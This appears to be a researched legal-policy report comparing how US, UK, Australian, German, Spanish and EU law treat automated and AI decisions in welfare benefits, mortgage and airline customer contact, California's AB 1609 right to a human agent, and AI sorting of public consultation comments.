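The requirement is clearest for the interview. eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements* provides that state employees hired on merit "shall perform the interviews", with exceptions for some disabled or elderly applicants, rural Alaska and disaster victims. For the decision itself, the regulation only bars "volunteers and other non-State agency employees" from certifying applicants. That wording excludes contractors but does not literally cover a computer program, which isn't anyone's employee.

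The statute has a similar gap. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration* section, the state personnel "utilized in undertaking such certification" must be merit employees. A state could argue that this governs how it hires the people it uses but doesn't require it to use any. The same section requires a state to report major changes, including a substantial shift of merit employees' work to automated systems, so Congress expected software to take over some of that work.

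The Agriculture Department rejects the broader argument. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Core Requirements* reserves both interviews and eligibility decisions for merit employees. In 2008 the Service concluded that the statute itself requires an interview with a state employee, so a state needs a waiver of the law to do otherwise. This is the better reading, since a rule about who may certify applicants would achieve little if a state could avoid it by having no person certify them. But this reading relies more on guidance for the final decision than for the interview.

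That guidance has both tightened and loosened while the statute's merit clause stayed the same. In January 2010, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) reserved any task involving contact with clients for merit employees, unless it approved an exception. By 2020, call-center workers without merit status could tell clients how their cases were progressing, according to FNS's *USDA Expands Staffing Flexibility for State Agencies*. FNS can still suspend a state's funds if workers without merit status do reserved tasks.

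The definition of merit personnel may loosen next. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised that states generally have discretion over how they staff such programs. North Carolina applied this advice in NCDHHS's *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025), which lets some contract agency workers determine eligibility if another county had already hired them on merit. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) reports that the department is still reviewing how the advice fits the SNAP statute, and invites states to propose trials of non-merit staff in the meantime.

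These changes concern which people may do the job, and a contract worker is still a person. But they could make it easier for a person to be involved in name only. A vendor could supply both the software and the one worker who approves its results, and as that worker's employer, the vendor would want to show that the software works.

### What the department leaves to staff

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lets states use certain bots (programs that follow fixed rules and exercise no discretion) if they notify USDA. States need approval before they use AI or any other advanced automation that the memo doesn't list.

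Illinois and New Mexico use bots to process periodic reports from households that report no changes. If the mother of two reports a new job, the bot passes her case to a merit employee. Georgia's bot fills in some renewal applications and looks for mismatches, but an employee must still renew the household's benefits. In Texas, a bot compares SNAP records with death records. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case to send a notice that benefits will end. A living person wrongly listed as dead could therefore receive that notice before any employee looks at the case.

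A state that wants to use AI must explain how the AI will affect access to the program and the duties of merit employees, and how the state will audit the AI's individual actions when someone appeals. This is meant to prevent a problem that Kevin De Liban, a lawyer, encountered when he challenged Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care. He told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

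Under the memo, a state that wants AI to conduct the interviews can also apply to run a demonstration project if its plan conflicts with the statute. The project requires a robust evaluation and must not raise costs. Because the memo is only guidance, a later administration could move AI tools into the group that requires only notice.

### The interview and the script

None of the state systems in the memo conducts an eligibility interview. Arizona's voice agent comes closest, because it asks callers the questions on their periodic report and records the answers.

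Healthy Together's *AI Interview Assistant* advertises software that listens to the benefits interview, writes the notes and suggests questions to the caseworker. The company claims this cuts the average interview from 45 minutes to between 10 and 15. A caseworker who reads out the suggested questions still conducts the interview and can ask about something the software missed, but if she asks only those questions, the software determines what the state learns about the family.

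In New York, AI has taken over a smaller part of the process. The worker must tell applicants about their rights and responsibilities, and USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Providing Information* allows a state to play a recording as long as the household can ask an eligibility worker questions. Dutchess County (2026) is testing an AI telephone assistant called EVA that recites these rights and responsibilities after the interview, in the client's preferred language, and records whether the client says they understand them. Staff use this time to finish their notes. More than 900 clients heard the recital in under two months.

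Reading a script aloud isn't deciding a claim, and hearing it in Spanish may help a client more than hearing a hurried employee read it in English. The legal question is whether a client who doesn't understand the script can still ask the worker about it. That is easy if the worker comes back on the line, but harder if she has moved on to the next case.

Dutchess County credits EVA with raising the share of applications it processed on time from 74 percent in July 2025 to 83 percent in July 2026. The county had used the script reader for only about six weeks by then, so other changes during the year could explain much of the rise. EVA also answered nearly 1,200 general calls, which saved 23 staff hours, or a little over a minute per call. Onondaga County's *Hello from EVA!* (2026) reports that a similar assistant there answers nearly one call in three.

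Requiring a human interview can also hurt the people it should protect. *SNAP cuts in Arizona tied to missed DES phone interviews* (Sanchez 2026) links a large fall in the number of SNAP recipients to an agency whose telephone system dropped calls. Nationally, one applicant in three is turned down for not completing the process rather than for being ineligible, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. An AI interviewer would answer the calls. But an AI system could provide much of the benefit by booking interviews or calling back after dropped calls, without replacing the worker.

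### AI that checks the worker

Michigan's AI system, MiCARA, reviews cases for likely errors and inconsistencies before the state pays benefits. A state official told legislators that it would be able to scan every case, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, quotes a state spokesperson who said the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". Nevada and West Virginia, which have bought a different system, describe the worker's role similarly. Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026) describes a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about policy. The tool's makers also say that the worker makes the decision.

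So no state here claims that AI is the required employee. Whether the employee's involvement is more than nominal depends on what she does when the software flags a case. Suppose MiCARA flags the mother of two because her pay varies from week to week. The employee might check the payslips and approve the application, or she might refuse it because she doesn't have time to check.

Federal funding gives states a reason to prefer the second response. Under a 2025 law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025. The main rate includes overpayments and underpayments but not families whom a state wrongly turned away, so it rises if the worker approves the mother and overpays her, but not if the worker wrongly refuses her. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a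 machine's recommendation even against other evidence, would push the worker in the same direction.

Michigan reported 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential errors, or less than nine dollars per review. It has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases, so nobody can tell how many families waited longer for no reason. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the ACLU also wants to know whether the state obtained federal approval before it began. The department's memo requires that approval for this kind of AI tool.

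### The hearing and Nevada's draft rulings

The hearing rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), requires that the official who presides had no part in the original decision. Those it allows to preside are all people, such as a state employee or "an individual under contract". The family can question witnesses, and the final decision must rest on the hearing record and give reasons. Someone other than the person who held the hearing may make that decision, a practice the US Supreme Court examined in the *Morgan* cases.

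An appeal is weak protection if it is the first time a person looks at a case. Michigan's earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years, and a state review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that there was no fraud in 93 percent of them. Michele Gilman, a law professor, told States Newsroom that people could reach a human reviewer only by appealing, and that even then nobody could explain the system's findings.

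In 2024 Nevada approved a contract of about $1.4 million for a Google AI system to help with unemployment appeals. Gizmodo reported that the system would draft a ruling from the hearing transcript for a human referee to review. Officials expected it to cut the time needed to write a ruling from several hours to about five minutes, and promised that no ruling would go out without human review. Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that the state would save that much time only if the review was cursory.

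The referee is better placed than an insurer's doctor who approves a batch of denials, because she has heard the witnesses herself. If she reads in the draft that a worker quit but remembers testimony that his manager fired him, she can correct it. But she may also read the draft's conclusion before she has reached her own, and she is less likely to notice an omission than a false statement. Federal law requires a "fair hearing, before an impartial tribunal" for people whose unemployment claims a state denies. Using a draft doesn't violate that requirement if the referee makes up her own mind.

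A mistake that the referee misses may be hard to undo. In Nevada, a court that reviews an unemployment case must accept the state's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. The court could reject a fact that the AI invented, because no evidence would support it. But if the AI misjudged which of two witnesses was more believable, and the referee signed the ruling, the court would probably have to accept the result. The state could test whether referees catch mistakes by planting errors in some drafts.

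### Social Security's telephone agent

In 2025 the US Social Security Administration began using an AI agent to answer calls to its national telephone line. Callers complained to reporters that it misunderstood them and made it difficult to reach an employee. These complaints are about access to the agency, since the agent doesn't decide who receives a pension or disability benefits. People whose claims the agency denies still have a right to a hearing, but that right doesn't entitle them to speak to a person by phone.

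Poor access can still cost someone money. Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, doesn't cover the months before a person applies. A telephone inquiry can count as the filing date if a formal application follows soon enough. Suppose a disabled man calls on January 28 to ask whether he qualifies, and applies on March 10. His benefits can start in February if the agency recorded his call as an inquiry, but not until April if the AI agent only told him the office's opening hours. Nobody decided to refuse him two months of benefits, so he may never know that he has something to appeal.

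### Laws that let a computer decide

With a deeming provision, no one has to pretend that an employee made the decision. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf. A claimant therefore can't overturn a refusal just because no human made it. She can still ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal on the ground that the refusal is wrong. The law requires an officer to be responsible for the computer, but that officer need not know anything about her case.

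Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Minister's control", and the law treats those decisions as the minister's own. A companion section lets the minister replace a program's decision with one that is better for the applicant if the program wasn't working correctly.

Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions only if another law permits them and they involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority could automate the calculation of a fee based on a vehicle's weight, but not a decision about whether a fee would cause undue hardship. The Agriculture Department makes a similar distinction in its memo, which lets bots apply "non-discretionary logic".

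Social benefits in Germany fall under a separate, looser provision, which permits full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must still take account of important facts that the claimant supplied and the automated process would miss. For example, if a claimant writes that her hours will fall next month, a person or program has to notice her letter so that the authority can consider this information even if the form had no box for it.

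Even laws that legislators voted for can come to permit more than anyone expected. Parliament openly approved automated decisions, but in 1998 a benefits computer mostly did arithmetic and applied fixed rules. A language model is also "a computer", and it could now judge whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, which Parliament could hardly have debated. Germany's general rule is less exposed to this problem because it depends on what the decision requires, not on what machines can do.

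### A letter without a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without a deeming provision. Pintarich owed the Australian tax office a large sum and asked it to cancel the interest. A tax officer entered details into a system that produced a standard letter, and did not check the letter before it went out. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office then told him the letter had been a mistake and he still owed interest.

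The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had concluded that Pintarich's interest should be canceled, so there was no decision for him to enforce.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when departments routinely use automated systems to make decisions in bulk. People have to be able to rely on an official letter without knowing what happened inside the office that sent it. Under the majority's approach, an agency could send a thousand letters and later disown any it regretted, on the ground that nobody had thought about them.

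Because the majority required human thought, the government was not bound by its own letter to Pintarich. The majority's reasoning has some force on these facts, since an officer had the power to cancel the interest and had not used it. It fits poorly with a system that an agency built to decide cases by itself. If such a system refused a pension, there might be no decision to challenge in court, because no mental process had taken place. That would leave the claimant worse off than a deeming provision would.

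### Robodebt

Australia already had a deeming provision for social security when it created Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. That provision allowed computers to make decisions, but it couldn't make an unlawful calculation lawful.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each two-week period. The scheme took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits he was entitled to for the other six. Averaging gave him an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 periods, including those in which he earned nothing, so the scheme calculated a debt he didn't owe.

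Before the scheme, staff picked out the most suspicious mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. From 2015 the government removed most of that work and sent people automated requests to explain the mismatch, sometimes years after they had thrown away their payslips. If they didn't answer, the government could use the averaged figure. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week by the end of 2016.

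Having a person approve each averaged debt would not have solved the legal problem, because averaging alone did not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Staff had sometimes used averaging before the scheme. But if staff had been required to ask for payslips, they would have found that many debts were wrong, and they could never have pursued so many. Appeals did not stop the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore.

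The government conceded in a test case in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

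The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations for the people affected, a clear way to seek review, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. It did not propose that a human make every decision. The government accepted those recommendations or agreed with them in principle, and consulted on a framework in late 2024. Parliament also amended the Privacy Act that year. From December 10, 2026, federal agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make by computer and what personal information they use to make them. A welfare recipient will be able to find out that a program may decide her case, but the amendment doesn't give her a right to have a person decide it.

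## What must a company do when a customer asks for a person?

A company's duty depends mostly on whether the rule explicitly requires a human. Older rules on mortgages, airlines and online shopping call for contact that is "live" or efficient, which gives companies some room to argue that a good AI voice agent is enough. California's AB 1609, in force from January 1, 2027, requires large companies to offer customers a human being, though that person doesn't need the power to solve the customer's problem.

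### Live contact with a borrower

When an American homeowner misses a mortgage payment, a federal rule called Regulation X requires the servicer (the company that collects the payments) to make "live contact" by talking to them, or to make a good-faith effort to do so, within 36 days of each missed payment. The servicer must then tell the borrower, where appropriate, about ways to avoid foreclosure.

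Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Early intervention requirements for certain borrowers*, live contact includes speaking on the telephone or meeting in person, but not "leaving a recorded phone message". The commentary doesn't specify who has to speak for the servicer.

Suppose an AI voice agent calls a man who missed his January payment. He says he has lost his job, and the agent tells him how to apply for lower payments. This call is more than a recorded message because he can ask questions and get relevant answers. It also fits the purpose stated in the commentary, which is to give the servicer a chance to discuss why the borrower is behind.

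On the other side, "live" usually means a person rather than a machine, and the CFPB wrote the rule in 2013, when a recording was the obvious machine to exclude. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the robocall law, which restricts both artificial and prerecorded voices. That ruling concerns consent to receive calls, so it only modestly supports excluding AI here.

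A neighboring rule, the CFPB's *Continuity of contact*, is clearer. It requires the servicer to assign "personnel" to the borrower by the 45th day and make them available by telephone. The commentary allows "a single person or a team of personnel", which rules out software on any ordinary reading. A servicer could argue that the CFPB mentioned personnel only where it wanted people. But the CFPB may equally have assumed that people would make the earlier call too. A servicer that uses AI for that call therefore has a reasonable argument but is taking a legal risk.

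A company can avoid the risk by having software dial and passing the call to an employee when the borrower answers. AI agents that try to reach borrowers are already on the market. Shetty describes them in *Reg X Early Intervention and Single Point of Contact*, written for a company that sells them. The rule also does not always require a call. If a borrower has missed six or more payments and never responds, a sentence in the monthly statement asking him to get in touch may be enough.

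The CFPB has been revising these rules and could settle the question openly. Its May 2025 interim rule removed pandemic-era additions but kept the duty to make live contact (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026, ABA Banking Journal reported that the CFPB was moving to finalize broader amendments it had proposed in 2024 (*ABA reminds CFPB of key recommendations on mortgage servicing reform*, 2026).

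### Live agents at airlines

Congress used similar wording for airlines in May 2024. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement to maintain a live customer chat or monitored text messaging number*, an airline must offer at least one of three services: a phone line "staffed by live agents", a chat where customers can reach a live agent, or a text number that connects them with one. The service must be free and available at all times.

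The law's wording suggests that Congress meant a human being by "live agent", although software companies now call their products "agents" and an AI voice agent does answer live. The people who staff a telephone line are normally employees. The chat provision is stronger evidence, because it requires access to a live agent "within a reasonable time, to the greatest extent practicable". A chatbot replies in seconds, so Congress would have had little reason to allow for a delay if the chatbot itself could be the live agent.

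An AI agent therefore probably doesn't satisfy the airline law. The National Consumers League (2024) and other consumer groups wanted more certainty and asked the Transportation Department to ensure that humans staff these channels. The department can write rules under the law. If it instead issued a memo accepting AI agents, an airline would have trouble defending that reading in court.

A passenger still has no right to a telephone call, because the airline can offer only chat. Someone stranded at two in the morning may have to start with a chatbot and wait a "reasonable time" for a person.

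### The Amazon judgment

For many years, European Union law instead regulated how well a customer could communicate with a company. The 2011 Consumer Rights Directive required online sellers to give their telephone number, fax number and email address "where available", so that consumers could contact them quickly and communicate efficiently.

A German consumer federation sued Amazon because its German website did not directly show customers a telephone number before they ordered. Customers had to click through to a contact page, where they could send an email, ask for a callback or start a chat. In July 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-649/17 that the Consumer Rights Directive did not require sellers to provide a telephone number in all circumstances, or to set up a new telephone line. A seller could use a contact form, chat or callback system if it allowed quick and efficient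 communication and was easy for customers to find. The court was trying to balance consumer protection against the costs to businesses, especially small ones.

The case was about channels of communication, and the court did not consider whether a human had to be at the other end. A company could use the judgment to defend an AI chat service, since a chatbot that finds a lost parcel in thirty seconds is quick and efficient. But the judgment doesn't establish that a chatbot is enough for every customer, because communication is hardly efficient if the chatbot can't deal with a problem and doesn't transfer the customer to someone who can.

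In 2017, a Berlin appeals court dealt with an extreme version of this problem under a separate law on online services. Google offered an email address, but anyone who wrote to it received an automatic reply saying that nobody would read the message. The court ruled this was not enough. An AI system that understands an email and answers it would be much easier to defend.

In 2020, in case C-266/19, the Court of Justice also ruled that a seller that appears from its website to use a telephone number for consumers must include that number in its information on canceling a purchase. EU legislators then amended the directive. Since May 2022, sellers have had to provide both a telephone number and an email address, which removes much of the freedom that Amazon won. The amended directive still doesn't require a person to answer the telephone.

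The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer users a means of communication that does "not solely rely on automated tools". The requirement covers online marketplaces, so a company that runs one can't leave all contact with users to a chatbot, even a quick and efficient one.

### California's right to a human agent

California's governor approved AB 1609 on September 28, 2026. Its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, calls it the Right to Human Customer Service Act. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. It defines a customer service agent as "a natural person" who works for or represents the business, so an AI system doesn't qualify.

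During its regular customer-service hours, a business must let customers ask for an agent on every platform where it provides customer service. They must be able to do so in an ordinary way, such as saying "agent" or choosing it from a menu. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, at which an agent will call or connect.

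The business can choose between them. A customer who asks for a person on Monday morning may therefore have to wait until Tuesday morning.

Once an agent has answered, the business must try not to keep the customer waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. It may not present a chatbot as human, and must tell the customer they are talking to a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled.

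The good-faith standard makes these duties less strict than they look. A business meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. A retailer with a sensible staffing plan may not have broken the law if a customer waits 40 minutes on a busy day. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's control.

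The law covers only customers whose account address is in California. It leaves out free services, and its 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour. Credit reporting agencies and lines reserved for business customers are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with the state's rules for them.

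Hospitals are exempt too, even when a patient calls about a bill or an appointment. That is a large exception, because Zbur cited people who need help with health care when arguing for the legislation.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. Customers can't sue under it, so their right to reach a person could go unenforced if prosecutors have other priorities. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. A legislative estimate put the cost to the state's Department of Justice at no less than the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if it hires enforcement staff, and at nothing if it brings no cases.

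### From five minutes to fifteen

Zbur's bill was much stricter at first. In January 2026, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced that under the bill, customers would reach a live representative within five minutes of asking. The legislature changed that limit and most of the other main terms.

| | March 2026 version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
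| Time on hold | 5 minutes at a time, 10 in total | Good-faith effort to stay within 15 minutes at a time, 1 hour in total |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | The business's regular customer-service hours |
| Telephone service | Online sellers must offer it | Not required of a business without it on January 1, 2027, if customers can promptly reach a person another way |
| Complaints | The business must have a complaint process | No such requirement |
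| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice of violations | Up to $5,000, then $10,000, with no need to prove a pattern |

The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill throughout. CalChamber's April letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), called the five- and ten-minute limits "nonstarters". One of its examples is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. An employee who rushes to check the documents might hand the money to a fraudster. This is a good argument against a strict limit on total hold time, but it doesn't justify a long wait to reach the employee, since nobody checks documents while the caller is in the queue.

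The coalition also argued that online businesses might need dozens of call centers to provide telephone service, and that customers would end up paying for them. The legislature removed the telephone requirement in stages. Until August, the exemption covered only businesses that had no telephone service on January 1, 2026. The legislature then moved the date to 2027, which gave companies time to close a telephone line before the law took effect, provided customers could still reach a person promptly in some other way.

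In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the libertarian Reason Foundation raised a different objection, that the March version didn't require companies to record how long customers waited, so the attorney general would have to prove repeated violations from complaints alone. The original outline in January had called for tracking mechanisms, but the March version omitted them, and the next version also dropped the complaint process. Prosecutors no longer have to prove a pattern, but they will probably still need a company's own call records to show that it missed the 15-minute limit.

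The foundation's preferred solution was to require companies to resolve customers' problems, whether through a person or a machine. This makes sense for a forgotten password, which software can often reset faster than an employee can answer the phone. But a company would have an incentive to count a problem as resolved when the customer had given up. A right to ask for a person gives that customer another option without requiring anyone to agree on whether the chatbot succeeded.

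The coalition wanted to require companies to provide a person only if the chatbot couldn't address the customer's concerns. The legislature did not adopt that condition, which could have made the chatbot's own assessment determine whether a customer who asked for a person got one.

Supporters replied that the bill left companies free to use chatbots. *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, presented the bill as an alternative to "endless hold times and AI loops". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, 12 percent would wait more than five minutes and another 16 percent at least 11 minutes. So fewer than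 a quarter of all respondents would wait longer than five minutes, while the law allows a wait of 15. The survey dates from 2024, and better AI may have changed some preferences.

The bill's sponsor was a union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, which argued that AI was frustrating customers and putting customer-service workers' jobs at risk. The law can help protect those jobs even if the workers can do little for callers.

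### Spain and online financial sales

Spain's Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, also gives customers the right to ask for a person. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity, water and telecommunications. They can't use an automated system as their only form of customer service, and they must answer 95 percent of telephone requests for a person in under three minutes on average. They have until late December 2026 to adapt.

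Spain's three-minute standard is much stricter than California's 15-minute limit, but it is partly an average, so a company can meet it while some callers wait far longer. California's limit applies to each request, although the good-faith standard and the option of an appointment weaken it.

Since June 19, 2026, EU consumers have had the right to "request and obtain human intervention" before signing a contract for a loan, insurance or another financial service sold at a distance, if the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot. The right continues after signing only in justified cases, and it doesn't apply where more specific EU rules do. The person must use the same language as the written information the consumer received before the contract. Directive 2023/2673, which contains the right, also requires the seller to explain the proposed contract adequately, including its main features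 and what it could mean for the consumer.

For example, a woman might ask a bank's chatbot what happens if she misses two payments on a loan. Even if it answers well, she can insist on talking to a person before she signs. If she asks for a person to explain a charge a year later, the bank may question whether her case is justified.

### An employee who reads out the chatbot's answer

Suppose a retailer charges a customer in Fresno twice for one refrigerator. Its chatbot tells her she placed two orders. She asks for a person and reaches an employee named Maria 11 minutes later. Maria, who has no power to issue a refund, types the question into the same AI system and reads its answer aloud.

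Maria satisfies the 15-minute duty in AB 1609. In another CalChamber letter, sent in June, the coalition asked the legislature to clarify whether a connection to any live representative was enough, or whether the representative had to be "capable of resolving the issue". The enacted text requires a connection to "a customer service agent" and doesn't mention the agent's skills or powers. It defines an agent as someone who provides customer service or support. The customer could argue that Maria provides neither, but that argument is weak because answering questions with the help of a computer is an ordinary part of the job.

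Maria could then transfer the customer to a colleague who can't issue refunds either. After four transfers with 14 minutes on hold each, the customer would have waited 56 minutes after first reaching Maria. The company would still be within both limits that apply after the first connection, even if nobody she spoke to could give her a refund.

The customer has a better case if the conversation takes place in writing. If the AI writes every message and Maria sends them under her name without reading them, the customer is really talking to a chatbot, and the company may have violated the ban on presenting a chatbot as human. The company would have a stronger case if Maria read and corrected the drafts, but the customer can't see whether she does.

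The other rules give different results when a company uses an employee like Maria, or replaces her with AI:

| Rule | Could AI replace the employee? | Can she just read out the AI's answer? | Can she lack the power to fix the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation X, live contact | Arguably | Yes, if the information is right | Yes |
| Regulation X, assigned personnel | No | Yes, if the information is accurate and complete | Yes, because others may decide on relief |
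| US airline law | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Possibly | Yes, if communication is efficient | Probably, if she can pass the problem on |
| California AB 1609 | No | Yes, on the telephone | Yes |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Not if the customer asks for a person | Probably | Probably, but the company must still answer a complaint |
| EU financial-sales right | Not if the consumer asks for a person | Only if she can explain the contract | Probably, before the sale |

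Regulation X comes closest to describing what a useful contact person does. A servicer needs policies designed to ensure that the employees assigned to a borrower give accurate information about the borrower's options, deadlines and application. These employees must also be able to retrieve the borrower's full payment history and pass documents to the people who decide on the application. An employee could do much of this with an AI system. But if the system gives her the wrong deadline and she repeats it, the borrower has not received the accurate information the rule calls for, even though he spoke to a person.

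The EU financial right also requires more than a human voice, because its purpose is to explain a contract. An employee can read out an AI's account of a loan, but if the consumer asks what a clause means for her and the employee can only repeat the text, the employee hasn't explained it. Article 22 of the GDPR also uses the phrase "human intervention", and the European guidance on it calls for a person who can change the decision. This is a reason to expect the employee to have some power to change decisions if a consumer asks for help after signing. That power matters less before the sale, when the consumer mainly needs to understand the offer and can still refuse it.

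In Spain, the customer who was charged twice for a refrigerator could make a formal complaint, and the company would have to resolve it within 15 working days, regardless of Maria's powers. The company could still refuse the refund, but it couldn't keep transferring the customer between employees who have no authority to help.

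## Has an agency consulted the public if software reads the comments?

An agency can probably let software sort the public's comments, as long as officials still find and answer the points that matter. Neither US nor British law specifies who must read a comment, and no court appears to have ruled on whether having AI read comments is enough. The main danger is that software accurately summarizes what most commenters think but leaves out the one comment that should have changed the decision.

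### What a consulting body owes the public

Most US regulations go through notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, and issues a final rule "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". Courts also require the agency to answer any significant comment, meaning one whose point, if true, would call for a change in the rule. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the agency's reasoning must also link the evidence to the final rule in a way a court can follow.

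British courts apply the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case about school closures in London. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information to respond intelligently, and allow them adequate time. It must conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reads the American duty more strictly than the Act's wording requires, since the Act doesn't mention manual review. In *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*, an entry in the Department of Health and Human Services' list of AI projects, the CDC says that the law requires manual review of comments and that staff review them all after software has grouped them.

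Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, argues in Notice & Comment that the Act and the cases plausibly require "certain forms of substantive human involvement", so an agency could not hand the entire process to AI. Requiring human involvement is easier to defend for making and explaining the decision than for reading the comments. If software finds an objection and an official weighs and answers it, the commenter has received what the courts require.

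### The Scottish trial of Consult

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyze the responses. The software proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

The first evaluation on a live consultation used responses to Scottish plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organizations. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) compared Consult's labels with corrections by six expert reviewers, who left the labels unchanged for 60 percent of responses.

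The average F1 score was 0.76. F1 combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and 1 means perfect agreement. If a reviewer identifies two themes and Consult finds only one of them, the score is 0.67. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62 percent of the time.

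The comparison probably makes Consult look more accurate than it is, because the Scottish reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own and may have accepted some they would not have picked themselves. Consult and the reviewers mostly ranked themes similarly, but on one question they put different themes first. Consult found 318 mentions of one theme and 277 of another, while the reviewers found 250 and 329.

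Consult did worst with points that its list of themes didn't cover. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or recorded negative feeling, and most of the missing themes had appeared in a longer list that Consult produced at the start. But once Consult had to choose from a fixed list, it rarely indicated that the list was incomplete.

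The reviewers in the trial checked every response, taking a median of 23 seconds each and longer over long answers. They told the evaluators they would prefer not to check every response in future. The UK government has promised that officials "will always review the themes" and the sorting of responses through an interactive dashboard. An official could keep that promise by looking at charts and running searches, without reading most of the responses.

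### What American agencies confirm

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says on its website that it may use AI to identify substantive comments, sort their arguments by topic and summarize them, while people supervise the process and draft the responses. But Goldberg (2026), in *An Assessment Of EPA's Progress In Deploying Artificial Intelligence In Regulatory Decision-Making*, notes that EPA's list of AI projects includes a pilot in which a regional office uses AI to prepare draft responses. Both statements could be true if the pilot doesn't cover the rulemakings the website describes. They could also both be true if EPA treats an employee who edits a machine's draft as its author, though the employee would then do much less than the website suggests.

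The U.S. Department of Transportation has confirmed part of what reporters describe. Its *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* lists a tool that categorizes and synthesizes comments "for agency review". In Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026), Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury says that the department uses AI to make rulemaking faster and that AI can "obviously help" officials digest tens of thousands of comments.

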